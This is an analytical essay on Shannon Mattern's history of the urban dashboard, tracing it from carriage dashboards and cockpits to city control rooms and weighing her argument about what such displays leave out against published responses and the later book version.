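# Shannon Mattern's "Mission Control: A History of the Urban Dashboard"

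## What is an urban dashboard, and how does Mattern trace its history?

*Mission Control: A History of the Urban Dashboard* is a March 2015 essay in Places Journal by Shannon Mattern, an American scholar of media and cities. It is about the screens that mayors and city managers use to follow conditions in their cities, such as the wall of monitors in Rio de Janeiro's operations center. Mattern traces these displays back through control rooms, cockpits and cars to the horse-drawn carriage, and argues that they leave out the aspects of a city that are hard to measure. The subject came from Rob Kitchin, a geographer at Maynooth University in Ireland, whose research project had helped launch a dashboard for Dublin the previous autumn.

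An urban dashboard is a screen, or a wall of screens, that gathers selected measurements of a city so that someone can read them at a glance. A simple one might hang in a transport office and show the current delay on every rail line, with the late lines in red. Dashboards mostly show indicators, which are numbers that officials record repeatedly to represent some condition, as the unemployment rate represents the job market. They also show some real-time data as sensors or computers collect it.

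Mattern takes the general definition of a dashboard from Stephen Few, a consultant on data display. In *Dashboard Confusion* (2004), Few complained that people in the software business were using the word for almost anything that put information on a computer screen. He defined a dashboard as "a visual display of the most important information needed" for some purpose, which fits on one screen and can be monitored at a glance, as a driver checks speed and fuel. Like a car's gauges, Few's dashboard shows users what is happening, but they have to investigate further to find out why. Mattern describes a more ambitious ideal, in which the display combines live readings with historical trends so that users can work out how and why things happened and then change what happens next.

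Not everyone liked the comparison with cars. In *Executive dashboards*, a discussion that Barry Tipping opened in 2003 on the website of Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on graphics, Tufte advised managers to avoid "heavy-breathing metaphors" such as mission control, the cockpit and the dashboard. Another contributor, Craig Pickering, explained where the comparison fails. A driver watches the road and glances down at the dials, but executives don't follow their business by looking out of the office window and occasionally glancing at a computer. A mayor in front of a wall of screens also lacks a direct view of the city comparable to a driver's view of the road.

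### Carriages and cars

Mattern dates the word "dashboard" to 1846, when it meant a board or leather apron at the front of a carriage that kept hooves and wheels from throwing mud on the passengers. In *Covid-19 Dashboards Are Vital, Yet Flawed, Sources of Public Information*, the digital media scholar Jacqueline Wernimont (2021) points to an American patent from the same year, in which Moses Miller described a dashboard that kept snow off the passengers of a sleigh. The difference is small, but Mattern uses mud as a metaphor for everything a dashboard keeps out of its user's sight, and the earliest document may not mention mud. Boards on early cars and trolleys did keep off debris from the road.

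Wernimont also explains how a splash guard became a place for instruments. The board was at the front of the vehicle, in the driver's line of sight. In the early 1900s builders began to mount steam, air and fuel gauges on it, which let drivers watch machinery above, below or behind them.

Mattern's example of this stage is the Model T Ford of 1908. In her account, the standard car had a single instrument, an ammeter, which measures electric current, and a speedometer cost extra. Drivers checked the fuel by dipping a stick into the tank, and learned that the engine had overheated when water gushed from the radiator. As engineers found ways to measure more things, car makers added more gauges. But by the mid-1950s, most models had a warning light, the so-called idiot light, in place of the oil gauge. A gauge lets a driver watch the oil pressure sink and judge how serious it is, while a light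 can only be on or off. The later "Maintenance Required" lamp stands for a set of measurements that the driver never sees.

Mattern describes this as a move from indexical to symbolic display. An index is physically connected to what it indicates, as the wet part of a dipstick is to the fuel, while a symbol, such as an amber lamp, works by convention. More generally, as the car took over more of the work of driving, the driver learned less from the dashboard about what the car was doing. But Mattern adds that current dashboards are crowded again, mostly with information that makes little difference to how anyone drives, because manufacturers want drivers to feel in command of a powerful machine.

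Specialist records confirm that the Model T had few instruments, but they contradict Mattern on the ammeter. According to the *Ford Model T Index*, an online parts reference, the speedometer was optional until February 1911, then standard until Ford dropped it during 1915. The index lists no factory instrument panel for 1909 to 1918; any instruments sat on the firewall, the partition between engine and driver. The ammeter arrived in 1919 along with electrical equipment. Trent Boggess, drawing on factory records in *Ignition Keys*, also places it on the instrument panels of the first 15,000 cars with electric starters. Mattern is right about the starter, which The Henry Ford's museum catalogue entry, *1919 Ford Model T Sedan*, describes as new that year and an extra expense.

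Mattern's statement that the car had no fuel gauge until 1909 is also misleading if it suggests that drivers then stopped measuring fuel with a stick. The Henry Ford's *Gasoline Dipstick, circa 1915* describes a wooden stick, marked "for Fords", from about six years later. It is inscribed with the words "gasoline gauge" and a patent date of May 1909, so the 1909 gauge may also have been a stick, though that is a guess. The essay is not a reliable source on the Model T, but these corrections don't weaken its argument. If anything, a car that left the factory in 1908 with no standard instruments is a better starting point for a history in which gauges multiply.

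### Cockpits and control rooms

Dials mattered far more in aircraft, because pilots came to depend on them to stay alive. Mattern, drawing on the architectural historian Branden Hookway, explains that pilots in the First World War flew mostly by sight and instinct, following landmarks or estimating their position from a log, a compass and a map. Altimeters, airspeed indicators and fuel gauges existed by the end of the war, but they were often inaccurate or hard to read, and most pilots still trusted their eyes.

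During the 1920s the military and instrument makers such as Sperry paid for research into flying by instruments. Mattern quotes Frederick Teichmann, who wrote in his 1942 *Airplane Design Manual* that by 1928 pilots could no longer rely on their senses at high altitude, in fog or on long flights. They needed radio beacons, gyroscopic compasses, turn indicators and at least twenty-five other devices. Mattern sees this as a new step in automation because machines now replaced some of the pilot's perception and thinking as well as manual work. Pilots trained in simulators to use the new instruments, and designers studied how to arrange the dials for someone who was cold, cramped and surrounded by noise.

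Wernimont complicates this part of the lineage by noting that aircraft builders historically spoke of control panels or instrument panels, not dashboards. Mattern therefore links the carriage to the cockpit by a similarity of purpose that she sees in retrospect. This is a legitimate way to write the history of a device, but it leaves the historian free to choose the ancestors. Military ancestors make the urban dashboard look like an instrument of command, and others would give it a different character.

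The next of them is the control room, where operators watch displays and send out responses. Mattern's example is the headquarters of No. 11 Group of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command at Uxbridge in September 1940, as the writer Robert Buderi described it in a history of radar. Plotters stood around a map table, and telephone lines ran to the airfields, which spoke to the planes by radio. A board of colored lights and numbers stretched across one wall, showing controllers the weather, the height of the barrage balloons that guarded key cities, and the state of the fighter squadrons. No one could have seen the whole air battle from a window, but the controllers could see it on the wall and act on it at once. Buderi calls the board a "totalizator", or tote board, after the boards that show bets and payouts at a racetrack. Wernimont adds a detail that helps Mattern's case: people in such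 wartime rooms briefly revived the word "dashboard" for the wall board of troop readiness before renaming it a tote board.

Chile built the strangest room in the essay. In the early 1970s the government of Salvador Allende attempted to manage the national economy with the help of Project Cybersyn, a decision-support system that the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed. (Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organizations.) Its center was a hexagonal operations room where officials would look at data, take decisions and send advice to companies by telex. Four of the six walls carried displays:

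- On one wall were four "datafeed" screens in fiberglass cabinets. Officials pressed buttons in the armrests of their chairs to choose among production graphs, economic charts and photographs of factories.
- Another had two screens with red warning lights, which blinked faster as a problem grew more urgent.
- A third showed Beer's Viable System Model, a diagram meant to remind those present of the cybernetic principles behind their decisions.
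- The last was a metal surface covered in fabric, on which users moved magnetic icons that represented parts of the economy.

Slide projectors behind the wall lit the datafeed screens, which looked like flat electronic monitors. People had drawn and photographed every slide by hand. The historian Eden Medina, whose book Mattern relies on, observes that keeping up the high-tech illusion "required a tremendous amount of human labor". An official could press a button to bring up a chart and see no sign of the people who had made it.

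Cybersyn fits only part of the pattern that Mattern found in the car. Drivers in the 1950s got fewer readings because the machine did more, while pilots got many more readings than before but lost the direct view. At Uxbridge and in Chile, people did much of the work behind the display, which hid that work or at least tidied it away. In all these cases, each step moves the user further from the thing measured and requires them to trust more people and equipment in between.

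### Traders and executives

The Bloomberg terminal, released in 1982, gave financial traders a control room on their desks. They could arrange windows across several screens to show current and past prices of shares, bonds and derivatives alongside news reports, since an uprising or an earthquake also moves markets. They could explain the figures to one another in messaging windows. Mattern compares the terminal's custom keyboard, which had color-coded keys for different kinds of securities, to the special controls of a cockpit. The terminal grew more complex over three decades, so "less information" doesn't describe it either.

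Mattern says other companies were slow to follow. She adopts Few's account, in which large firms spent the 1980s and 1990s collecting data without much thought about which indicators were meaningful. After the Enron scandal of 2001, in which a large American energy company was found to have hidden its debts, chief information officers embraced dashboards as a means of accountability. Mattern herself adds that dashboards could not spread until there was a recognized field of data science and a public willing to judge things by data.

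The year 2001 is about half a century too late as the date when executives took to dashboards. Wernimont reports that by the 1950s business leaders in both France and the United States were enthusiastic about corporate dashboards (*tableaux de bord* in French), which set out sales and production figures in tables and diagrams for the chief executive. She relies on the accounting historian Anne Pezet, who worked through the archives of three industrial companies, Lafarge, Pechiney and Saint-Gobain, for *The history of the french tableau de bord (1885-1975)* (2009).

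Scholars disagree about where the French practice began, but the dates they propose are all well before 2001. An article summary on the Management And Accounting Web credits process engineers at the turn of the twentieth century, who wanted to understand cause and effect in production. It adds that *tableau de bord* is the ordinary term for the dashboard of a car or aircraft. Pezet counts the central role of engineers among the assumptions behind a "myth". *Did the French tableau de bord appear in banks?* examines an earlier possible origin at the bank Crédit Lyonnais between 1870 and 1890, when managers needed information to compare and control a growing network of branches.

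The dashboard also had forerunners in the United States. Gene Castellano's *The DuPont Company's Chart Room* (2015) describes a room that the chemical company set up in 1919 near its executive committee's offices. Charts for each business showed sales, expenses, earnings and return on investment for the current year and the previous ten. At first, staff turned the charts like pages in a rack while managers rolled along on wheeled chairs. Later, the charts moved instead, hanging from a monorail. By 1950 DuPont had 350 charts, and that year it presented the system to other companies at an American Management Association conference. The room stayed in use until the early 1970s, when booklets replaced it. Executives in 1950 used the charts much as Mattern's officials use screens, but without computers or data science.

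Computerized versions also existed well before Enron. Rick Crandall (2009), who helped create graphical "executive information systems" at the software firm Comshare, recalls that they took off in the mid-1980s. Even Few seems to have seen the continuity, since a reviewer's note on Few's *Information Dashboard Design* says the book introduces dashboards as a new form of those systems and attributes the popularity of dashboards to recent corporate scandals. Mattern herself cites the Oxford English Dictionary, which dates the business sense of the English word "dashboard" to 1990.

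A narrower claim does stand up, that dashboards for monitoring a company's compliance with rules emerged only "in the post-Enron era", as the Accenture consultant Royce Bell said in an article by the trade publication ITBusiness.ca. The scandal probably led companies to buy a lot of dashboard software, but executives had already been running companies from a page of indicators for decades. Neglecting that earlier practice matters more for Mattern's history than getting the date wrong. She traces the dashboard from war rooms to trading floors to city halls and mostly skips the boardroom, where the first city governments in her account found their model.

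### City halls

Charlotte, North Carolina, is the clearest example. Mattern places its experiment at about the same time as CompStat, the crime-mapping system that New York's police introduced in 1994. *The City of Charlotte*, a handbook chapter on the case, reports that the city began using its first scorecard in 1996. The city had borrowed the Balanced Scorecard, a method that the accounting professor Robert Kaplan and the consultant David Norton published in 1992. Companies that adopt it track customers, internal processes, and learning and growth as well as finances. Kaplan and Norton (1992) told managers to think of it as the dials in an airplane cockpit.

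Mattern is partly right to call the Balanced Scorecard a "total quality management" strategy, after the school of management that seeks steady reductions in defects and delays. In *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*, Kaplan (2010) acknowledges a debt to the quality movement, particularly to a scorecard at the semiconductor company Analog Devices. But he and Norton also learned from that scorecard's failure. An Analog vice president told their research group that every quality measure on it had improved dramatically while the share price fell by nearly 70 percent in three years. Kaplan and Norton concluded that a firm had to connect its quality measures with results for customers and owners, and they built the Balanced Scorecard to do so. Kaplan also names an older precursor, a General Electric project of the 1950s that proposed one financial and seven nonfinancial measures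 for each division.

Charlotte's version let officials compare each department's results with goals that elected politicians had set. The city council chose five focus areas: housing and neighborhood development, community safety, transportation, economic development and the environment. The City of Charlotte (2014) still used these headings in its year-end report, which stated that departments had met 86 percent of their performance targets. A council can vote to change what its city's dashboard measures, whereas the dials on a car depend on how the engine works. Charlotte's newer *Strategic Progress Tracker*, which follows priorities from a 2024 council meeting, also has five areas, but "well-managed government" is now one of them and the environment no longer has its own heading.

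By the time Mattern wrote, many governments had opened their dashboards to the public, a change she traces from Baltimore's CitiStat program onward. Residents could use the State of Michigan's "Mi Dashboard" to look up education, health, infrastructure, public safety and several other subjects. For each measure, the site showed a "prior" and a "current" figure with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, which, like an idiot light, gave one of two signals instead of a reading. Clicking further brought up a graph of annual trends and the name of the data source, but little about how the number was produced.

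Kaplan had warned against compressing measures too far. He imagined a pilot with a single needle that showed a weighted average of fuel, altitude, arrival time and distance from other planes, and doubted that many passengers would feel comfortable. Michigan kept its measures separate and gave each its own icon, but Mattern calls it an open question what the public was supposed to do with the information. Wernimont's history suggests why the question arises in Michigan and not at Uxbridge. Drivers, air commanders and chief executives could act on what their dashboards showed them, but a Michigan resident who saw a thumb pointing down could do very little about it directly.

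London's display was for a more powerful reader, the mayor. Twelve iPads hung in a wooden panel in the mayor's office at City Hall, in three rows of four. They ran on the City Dashboard, a website that the Centre for Advanced Spatial Analysis at University College London launched as a prototype in 2012 with government funding. The site combined live data on weather, air quality, trains and road congestion, from city agencies and the center's own sensors, with local news and social media trends. It also had a "happiness index", which the researchers derived from the emotional tone of Londoners' posts. A mayor can't check this index by direct observation, as they could a weather report.

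## What does Mattern say a dashboard hides, and does the argument hold?

Mattern starts her argument with the carriage dashboard, a board that kept mud off the passengers. In Places Journal, she writes that a city's dashboard similarly screens out uncleaned data, variables unrelated to "key performance", and anything that doesn't lend itself to numbers and charts.

A government that wants to know whether its city is safe has to decide what to count. Arrests, burglaries and calls to the police would each give a different picture of safety. Social scientists use "operationalizing" to mean turning a broad aim into something countable. Whatever officials can't operationalize, or choose not to, never appears on the dashboard. In her earlier article *Interfacing Urban Intelligence* (2014), Mattern named beauty and affect (feeling) as aspects of a city that machines may never be able to read.

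The display also hides how people produced the data it shows. Mattern imagines a satellite weather map next to a traffic map, a ticker of city spending and a word cloud of residents' moods. Each comes from a different method with its own assumptions, but users learn little from the screen about where the data come from.

Mattern argues that a dashboard implies an epistemology, an account of what counts as knowledge, in which knowing a city means having its indicators. She argues that it also implies an ontology, an account of what a city is and what parts it has. Users may come to see the city as the sum of its weather, crime, energy use and jobs. Officials who see it that way may believe they can govern from the display alone. As British prime minister, David Cameron said he could run the government from his smartphone. Residents are left with a few roles, such as supplying data, watching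 it or building an app, and even the app has to follow the dashboard's protocols.

Mattern's claims about selection are true of every dashboard, almost by definition. Her claims about users are harder to establish, because they concern what people believe and do, and she doesn't report any observations of mayors or residents using dashboards. She presents the danger to officials as a risk. She also grants that dashboards open data to the public and make a city's infrastructure visible.

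"Mud" covers different kinds of omission. Beauty may be impossible to measure, but many other things are missing only because nobody chose to count them. A city could add them, or publish its calculations, and still keep its dashboard. What can be measured also changes. Mattern's history includes many new gauges, and London's happiness index was an attempt to measure a feeling.

### Fire and poverty

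Mattern takes her example of an official misled by a dashboard from Adam Greenfield, an urbanist and designer who has written against smart cities. In a 2014 blog post that she quotes, Greenfield imagines a mayor whose expensive new dashboard shows that fires mostly break out where poor people live. The mayor clears the poor people out and takes credit for doing something about fire. Greenfield adds that some underlying factor may have produced both the fires and the concentration of poverty.

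Greenfield gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose the underlying factor is old housing, which is cheap to rent and has old wiring. A poor district and a rich one have 10,000 homes each. Homes with old wiring have 10 fires per 1,000 homes each year, and other homes have 2. Old wiring is in 80 percent of the homes in the poor district and 20 percent in the rich one.

| | Poor district | Rich district |
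|---|---|---|
| Homes with old wiring | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fires in those homes | 80 | 20 |
| Other homes | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Fires in those homes | 4 | 16 |
| All fires | 84 | 36 |

The mayor's dashboard shows the bottom row beside a map of poverty and omits the wiring. The poor district has more than twice as many fires, but poverty itself doesn't add to the risk, since a home with old wiring is equally likely to burn in either district. If the two populations swapped homes, the old houses would still have 84 fires a year. Rewiring them would reduce the number to 20. Demolishing the district would bring its count to zero, which would look like a success on the dashboard, but the tenants would have to find other cheap housing, probably with old wiring.

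The mayor has committed an ecological fallacy, which is drawing a conclusion about individuals from group figures. A rich household with old wiring has five times the risk of a poor household without it, and you can't see that by comparing district totals.

The example is a good warning against acting on a correlation, but it supports less of Mattern's case than it seems to. Inspectors could count homes with old wiring, so the missing factor is measurable. The dashboard leaves it out, and a printed table with the same gap would have misled the mayor just as badly. The harder problem is that the mayor can't tell from the screen what is missing, while a firefighter or a tenant might know. Greenfield also says that the literature of operations research is full of consequential decisions made on equally shoddy grounds, but the passage Mattern quotes gives no example.

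### The debt to Kitchin, Lauriault and McArdle

Much of the essay's theory comes from *Knowing and governing cities through urban indicators, city benchmarking and real-time dashboards* (Kitchin, Lauriault and McArdle, 2015), which Mattern cites at several steps of her argument. The 2015 article also cites Mattern's 2014 article on the illusion that anyone can picture a whole city at once.

Kitchin and colleagues object to the "realist epistemology" of dashboards, which assumes that a city exists independently of its observers and that officials can measure it objectively, so that a chart shows the city as it is. They argue that people make data, using particular instruments and categories for particular ends. Kitchin and McArdle (2016) point out in *Urban data and city dashboards* that even a city's population depends on where someone draws the boundary and whether they count seasonal migrants.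 Kitchin uses the term "data assemblage" for the data together with the people, institutions, money, rules and machines that produce them. If any of these changes, the indicator may change while the city stays the same.

Such choices can greatly change what a map shows. Kitchin and colleagues mapped the same figures for vacant housing using three sizes of statistical district, and the pattern changed each time. A government that wanted to invest in the worst-affected areas would pick different places depending on the map. Because indicators influence spending and policy in this way, Kitchin and colleagues also say that they help to produce the city they describe.

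Realism may be the wrong thing to criticize, though. Greenfield's example works only if there is a fact about why the houses burn that the mayor has missed. The fires are real too, however the fire department came to count them. A realist can accept everything Kitchin and colleagues say about categories and boundaries, and conclude that the mayor's figures are incomplete or badly made. Kitchin and colleagues are better read as criticizing overconfidence, as careful realists also do.

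Their distinction between two ways of using indicators is more useful for testing Mattern's argument. Some cities use indicators to reward and punish. In Baltimore, managers met every week in a special room to review the figures, set new targets and discipline departments that fell short. Michael Bloomberg's administration in New York also set performance targets for each division. Officials who govern this way tend to see the city as a machine with levers and the dashboard as its cockpit.

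Other cities use indicators as context. Since the late 1990s, a number of cities in Flanders, Belgium, have shared a "City Monitor" of nearly 200 indicators. Politicians consult it alongside other evidence when they make policy, and they don't cut anyone's budget because a number fell. Kitchin and colleagues quote the planning scholars Judith Innes and David Booher, who compare an indicator to a high temperature, a symptom that doesn't identify the disease or its cause.

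Mattern mentions the managerial approach but not the contextual one, and her argument fits the managerial approach much better. A Baltimore manager whose job depends on a figure has good reason to treat it as what matters, while a Flemish official who reads the monitor alongside other evidence already knows that the indicators don't capture everything about the city. But her complaint about hidden methods applies to both approaches. Kitchin and colleagues say that even contextual users favor numbers over other knowledge and seldom acknowledge the politics and technical flaws behind the numbers.

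### The published responses

In January 2015, two months before Mattern's essay appeared, the journal *Regional Studies, Regional Science* printed the article by Kitchin and colleagues with three responses to it. Most of the points in those responses are also relevant to Mattern's argument.

Michael Batty, an urban modeler, belonged to the University College London center that built the London dashboard. In *A perspective on city dashboards* (2015), he defends raw real-time feeds, such as the weather or the state of the underground, as comparatively neutral. But he adds that the closer data are to their raw source, the less useful they are for judging how well a city performs. To judge performance, someone has to combine and classify the data for a purpose, and that purpose introduces biases. If Batty is right, no city can escape Mattern's first step by showing only raw feeds, because the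 display would be neutral but of little help in governing.

Batty also doubts that anyone has shown what these displays are for. The London dashboard was mainly a proof of concept, and he thinks it would be understandable to conclude that "hype and spin" had dominated the use of dashboards so far. He calls for studies of their use and relevance from the moment cities introduce them. His doubts are a problem for Mattern as well as for enthusiasts, since a screen that officials hardly use can't do much to change how they see their city.

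Matthew Wilson, a geographer who studies mapping technology critically, was more concerned with money. His response, *Flashing lights in the quantified self-city-nation* (2015), grew out of a lecture at Maynooth the previous March. In the abstract, posted on Life After GIS as *Quantified Self-City-Nation* (2014), Wilson likens smart cities to the gadgets people wear to track movement and sleep, and describes both as ways of controlling attention. Kitchin and colleagues take his main concern to be that dashboard projects are tools for accumulating capital. Mattern touches on this when she complains that dashboards encourage people to treat data as a resource to be sold, but she says little about who profits.

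Meg Holden, an urban studies scholar in Vancouver, and Sara Moreno Pires, a researcher at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, dissented in *The minority report* (2015). They agree that indicators never show a city as it is, but they deny that this failing is special to indicators, because everyone understands the world through some framework and nobody has a "god's eye view". They also argue that deciding with less data is at least as likely to do harm as deciding with bad data. In their experience, many people's main frustration was that governments wouldn't release the data.

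Holden and Moreno Pires also offer counterexamples to the idea that residents have little to do. Seattle residents chose the number of salmon returning to spawn as an indicator for their city because it reflected cultural heritage, economic opportunity and environmental health. The campaign group 350.org built a movement around the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and about 400,000 people marched in New York. The salmon count is the better reply to Mattern because it is an urban indicator that residents picked, and it captures some of what she says gets lost. The carbon dioxide figure isn't about a city, and it took a campaign to get people to march.

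Kitchin, Lauriault and McArdle (2015) replied in *Urban indicators and dashboards* that they were not against dashboards, which they had been building for 15 years. They listed nine questions, including whether indicator data contain errors, whether people under scrutiny game the figures, and whether dashboards are useful, and answered yes to all nine. They said other builders privately agree but carry on as if the answers were no, because claiming to be neutral wins arguments. Despite their tone, both sides think that indicators are partial and useful. They disagree mainly about whether builders mislead people about how partial indicators are, and how much harm that does.

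In *What is a Dashboard* (2023), an excerpt from the 2022 book *Being with Data*, the media theorist Nathaniel Tkacz says a dashboard consists of a display, data and a cognitive function, meaning that it helps someone monitor or understand something. Designers try to make users relate to data in a particular way, but Tkacz says how far any one dashboard achieves this "can only be determined empirically". If so, Mattern can learn from a dashboard's design what it encourages users to think, but not whether they think it. Tkacz describes university staff looking at their performance dashboard with a manager, and suggests that readers may have laughed at the shortcomings of their own dashboards, which would mean they hadn't mistaken them for the whole of their work.

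### The Outlook Tower

Mattern's alternative is a Victorian building. The Outlook Tower in Edinburgh began in the 1850s as an observatory, and Patrick Geddes, a Scottish polymath and town planner, bought it in 1892 to turn it into a museum of the city and its place in the world. Visitors started at the top and worked down. Mattern's account and Socks Studio's *From Vision to Knowledge* (2020) together give the route:

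- In the camera obscura, a darkened room, a mirror and lenses cast an image of the city outside onto a round white table. Visitors saw everything from the slums to the seats of authority, and how social conditions varied with the lay of the land.
- On the terrace roof they saw the same region in daylight, and noticed the weather, the seasons in the gardens and the direction of the sun.
- The Edinburgh room covered the city's archaeology and historical growth.
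- The Scotland room covered the country's topography, history and social conditions.
- The next room, for the English-speaking countries, dealt with the British Empire and had an alcove for the United States.
- Below it was a room for Europe.
- The last room was for the world. In 1899 it still lacked the great globe that Geddes hoped to install.
- The basement held results of the work done upstairs, along with classifications of the arts and sciences from Aristotle or Bacon to Comte and Spencer.

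Along the way visitors saw a telescope, a small weather station and surveying instruments, which showed them how people obtained such knowledge. According to the Patrick Geddes Trust's *The First Outlook Tower*, Geddes meant the visit to prepare people to take an active part in civic life. Mattern admires the Tower because it gave visitors an overview, showed them how people had produced it, and then sent them back out into the streets.

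But Geddes also chose what to include in the Tower. He put Edinburgh at the center and gave the empire its own floor, so visitors saw much of Africa and Asia as British possessions or as part of whatever fitted into the unfinished room for the world. Charles Zueblin, an American sociologist who described the Tower in 1899, remarked that the basement threw light on the intellectual development of its "presiding genius". An objection to dashboards for leaving things out would therefore apply equally to the Tower.

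Mattern has a good answer to this, which is that the problem is hiding the selection. In *Interfacing Urban Intelligence* she asks designers to show citizens how a city's systems fit together and where they don't. The Tower put its instruments on view, so visitors could see how measurements were made. It is less clear that they could see how the subjects were chosen. A visitor could learn from a surveying instrument how someone mapped Scotland, but not why the Tower gave the empire a floor.

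The comparison is also a little unfair because the Tower served a different purpose. Visitors came to learn and could take their time, whereas an official watching for floods needs to know within seconds which streets are under water. Tkacz's definition of a dashboard requires a changing display and rules out posters, so most of the Tower wasn't a dashboard. The Tower is a better model for teaching citizens or training new officials than for control room screens.

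### Anecdotes and footnotes

Whether a dashboard improves a government depends partly on what it replaces. Kitchin and colleagues acknowledge that anecdote, cronyism and favors for clients have plagued decision-making in many cities, and Mattern quotes their claim that dashboards offer evidence "far superior to anecdote". A mayor who would otherwise send fire inspectors wherever a friend owned property would do better using the district totals, even if those totals leave out the wiring.

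The reply is that dashboards can push out good knowledge along with the bad. Kitchin and colleagues worry that hard figures displace interviews, focus groups and policy analysis, as well as what people learn from experience. A mayor who has resolved to stop listening to anecdotes won't listen to the firefighter who has seen the wiring, because an anecdote is all the firefighter has. The objection defeats the claim that cities were better off without indicators, but Mattern doesn't make that claim. It doesn't refute her warning against governing by instrument alone.

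Cities might also meet most of the complaint by documenting their data. Kitchin and colleagues want every dashboard to publish the "lineage" of its figures: who collected them, how, what anyone did to them afterwards and how large the errors might be. Holden and Moreno Pires point out that the web makes this easier, because users can click from a chart to its sources. But few cities were doing this. Kitchin and McArdle report that the open data sites of London, Paris and Dublin gave the source and date of their data but no measures of quality.

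Boston's CityScore shows how much simple documentation could fix. It gave residents a daily table of scores, where a score above 1 meant a service was beating its target and a score below 1 meant it was falling short. Some services were listed only by unexplained acronyms, and the site didn't say how officials calculated the scores or set the targets. A resident who saw a score of 0.9 could tell that a service was missing its target, but little else. Publishing the formula and the targets would let residents check whether a service had improved or the city had just set an easier target.

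Documentation has limits, though. Kitchin and McArdle note that the ability to interpret data varies widely, even among planners and policymakers, and a display read at a glance has little room for caveats. More importantly, lineage describes only the data a city has. A thorough note on how the fire department counts fires wouldn't cover the wiring in the houses. To learn about that, the mayor would need to talk to someone who had been inside them. Mattern recommends something similar at the end of the essay, where she says that "from time to time" we also need to "tramp around in the mud".

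## What changed when the essay became a book chapter?

Mattern has published her history of the dashboard three times, first as an essay. James Brasuell's *A History of 'Urban Dashboards' and their Impact on City Governance* (2015) summarized the essay for the planning news site Planetizen on March 9.

Mattern later published a version of the essay, called "Urban dashboards", in *Understanding Spatial Media* (2017), an introduction to digital maps and location data for students and practitioners. Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault, whose article had supplied much of the essay's theory, edited the book with Matthew Wilson, who had written one of the responses to that article. They put her chapter in the part on technologies, between chapters on social media and geodesign, rather than in the part on consequences.

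The third version is "City Console", the first chapter of Mattern's *A City Is Not a Computer* (2021). The book is part of a series of short volumes that Princeton University Press and Places develop from the journal's articles, according to the notice *"A City Is Not a Computer" Is Published*. In *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 365*, Mattern told The Overhead Wire that editors had suggested the book and that her pieces on urban data were among those with the widest reach. Archidose's *A City Is Not a Computer* (2021) matches each of the four main chapters to one Places essay. But in *Episode 11*, another podcast interview, Mattern says she wove together eight or nine articles.

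Mattern had doubts about making the book, since the essays were already free online and a printed book can't keep up with changing technology. In a 2023 interview, *Shannon Mattern on her book, A City is not a Computer*, she told Elliott Montpellier that she went ahead because readers thought the essays would gain from being side by side, and because academics in her fields still value books most. She was also tired of scholars who mistook heavily researched online essays for blog posts, and of books about cities and technology by "Men With Big Ideas" who cited nobody.

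Mattern argues in the book that cities contain many kinds of knowledge, and that planners who treat a city as a computer notice only the kinds they can turn into data. They miss much of what librarians, repair workers, longtime residents and indigenous communities know. She wants cities to keep using computing, but to graft it onto this other knowledge.

"City Console" gives the thesis its first example, the dashboard, which officials already use. The book's other chapters also support the chapter's argument. Mattern had to end the 2015 essay with an alternative to the dashboard, the Outlook Tower, but the book has whole chapters on public libraries and maintenance. Bert (2021), reviewing the book for *Civil Engineering* magazine, reads the second chapter as an account of what dashboards obscure, such as local knowledge, culture and history.

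### From mission control to talisman

Mattern kept many paragraphs of the essay nearly word for word, but she rewrote the opening. These are the main differences:

| Passage | Essay, 2015 | Chapter, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First scene | Houston's control room, as films portray it | Rio de Janeiro after the floods and mudslides of 2010 |
| Examples of Rio's data | Transit video and crime statistics | Waste collection and social services |
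| London's wall of iPads | "Almost parodic" | "Charmingly" eccentric |
| The age of "dashboard governance" | The present | The first two decades of the century |
| Possible aims of a dashboard | Efficiency, sustainability, profit | Efficiency, security, profit, resilience to climate change |
| Michigan's website | Typical of such projects | Defunct, but typical of a reductive way of thinking |

The chapter's new opening scene is fairer to city officials than the essay's, which presents the control room as a fantasy borrowed from the movies. The chapter first explains that the city had suffered deadly weather, which is a good reason to want data on rainfall and power failures on one wall.

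The chapter also changes most of the essay's present tense to past. Michigan's site no longer existed by 2021, and Mattern notes that it had offered the public little guidance on using its figures. Some of the London dashboard's feeds had frozen and some of its fields were empty. The book shows this with pictures of the screen in 2014 and 2020.

The Places Journal essay had already reported that LIVE Singapore!, a platform for real-time city data, was dormant, and that Amsterdam's dashboard was offline while its hosts moved servers. By the time of the book chapter, Mattern's own leading examples had been abandoned too. This helps her argument by showing how much a display depends on people who keep the data flowing, but it also makes her fear of governing by the screen alone less pressing in those two cases.

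Mattern also rearranged the history. The essay introduced David Cameron's dashboard near the start, alongside the control rooms. The chapter places it chronologically and adds that Cameron turned to a BlackBerry after the government banned iPads from cabinet meetings for security reasons. Mattern also added the claim that dashboards spread from companies to governments "primarily via police departments". Baltimore fits this claim, because its mayor built CitiStat when crime was high, but Charlotte took its scorecard straight from business. Mattern did not change Few's account of Enron, so the evidence that executives used dashboards decades earlier also counts against the chapter.

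The largest addition is a comparison of dashboards to talismans, objects that people trust to protect them and bring a good future. It seems to come from the name of the London screen, which the essay called the City Dashboard and the chapter calls the TALISMAN City Dashboard. A talisman's spell may not work, or nobody may have "charged" the object properly. Mattern sees similar risks for officials who rely on a screen to see what is coming. The feed may freeze, the connection may drop, someone may have set up the algorithm badly, or the "truth" on display may be a fiction.

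Mattern had used mud to describe what a dashboard leaves out, and she adds the talisman to explain why people trust what it shows. The addition is useful because an official could know that a display is incomplete and still rely on it too much. But the evidence for this trust is thin. In the opening pages, it is mainly one administrator's remark that aggregating data becomes "a kind of religion".

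The comparison also breaks down in an important way, because officials can check what a dashboard shows. If the screen shows a dry street, they can send someone to look, whereas someone who wears a charm against floods can explain away almost any flood. Staff can notice and repair frozen feeds and lost connections, but an error that looks normal, such as an old figure that still appears current, is more dangerous. Daniel Koehler (2022), in a review also titled *A City Is Not a Computer*, complains more generally that vivid metaphors are easy to reverse.

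Montpellier raised a different problem with the talisman comparison. The book defends local and indigenous knowledge, which often includes religion, so it is awkward to criticize dashboards by likening them to a sacred object. Mattern replied that her target was the belief that collecting enough data makes people all-knowing. She added that different ways of knowing are always entangled, and that cities need both numbers and qualitative knowledge. Her reply clarifies her target, but the comparison is still awkward because it only works as a criticism for readers who already think that talismans don't work.

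### New York, India and Indonesia

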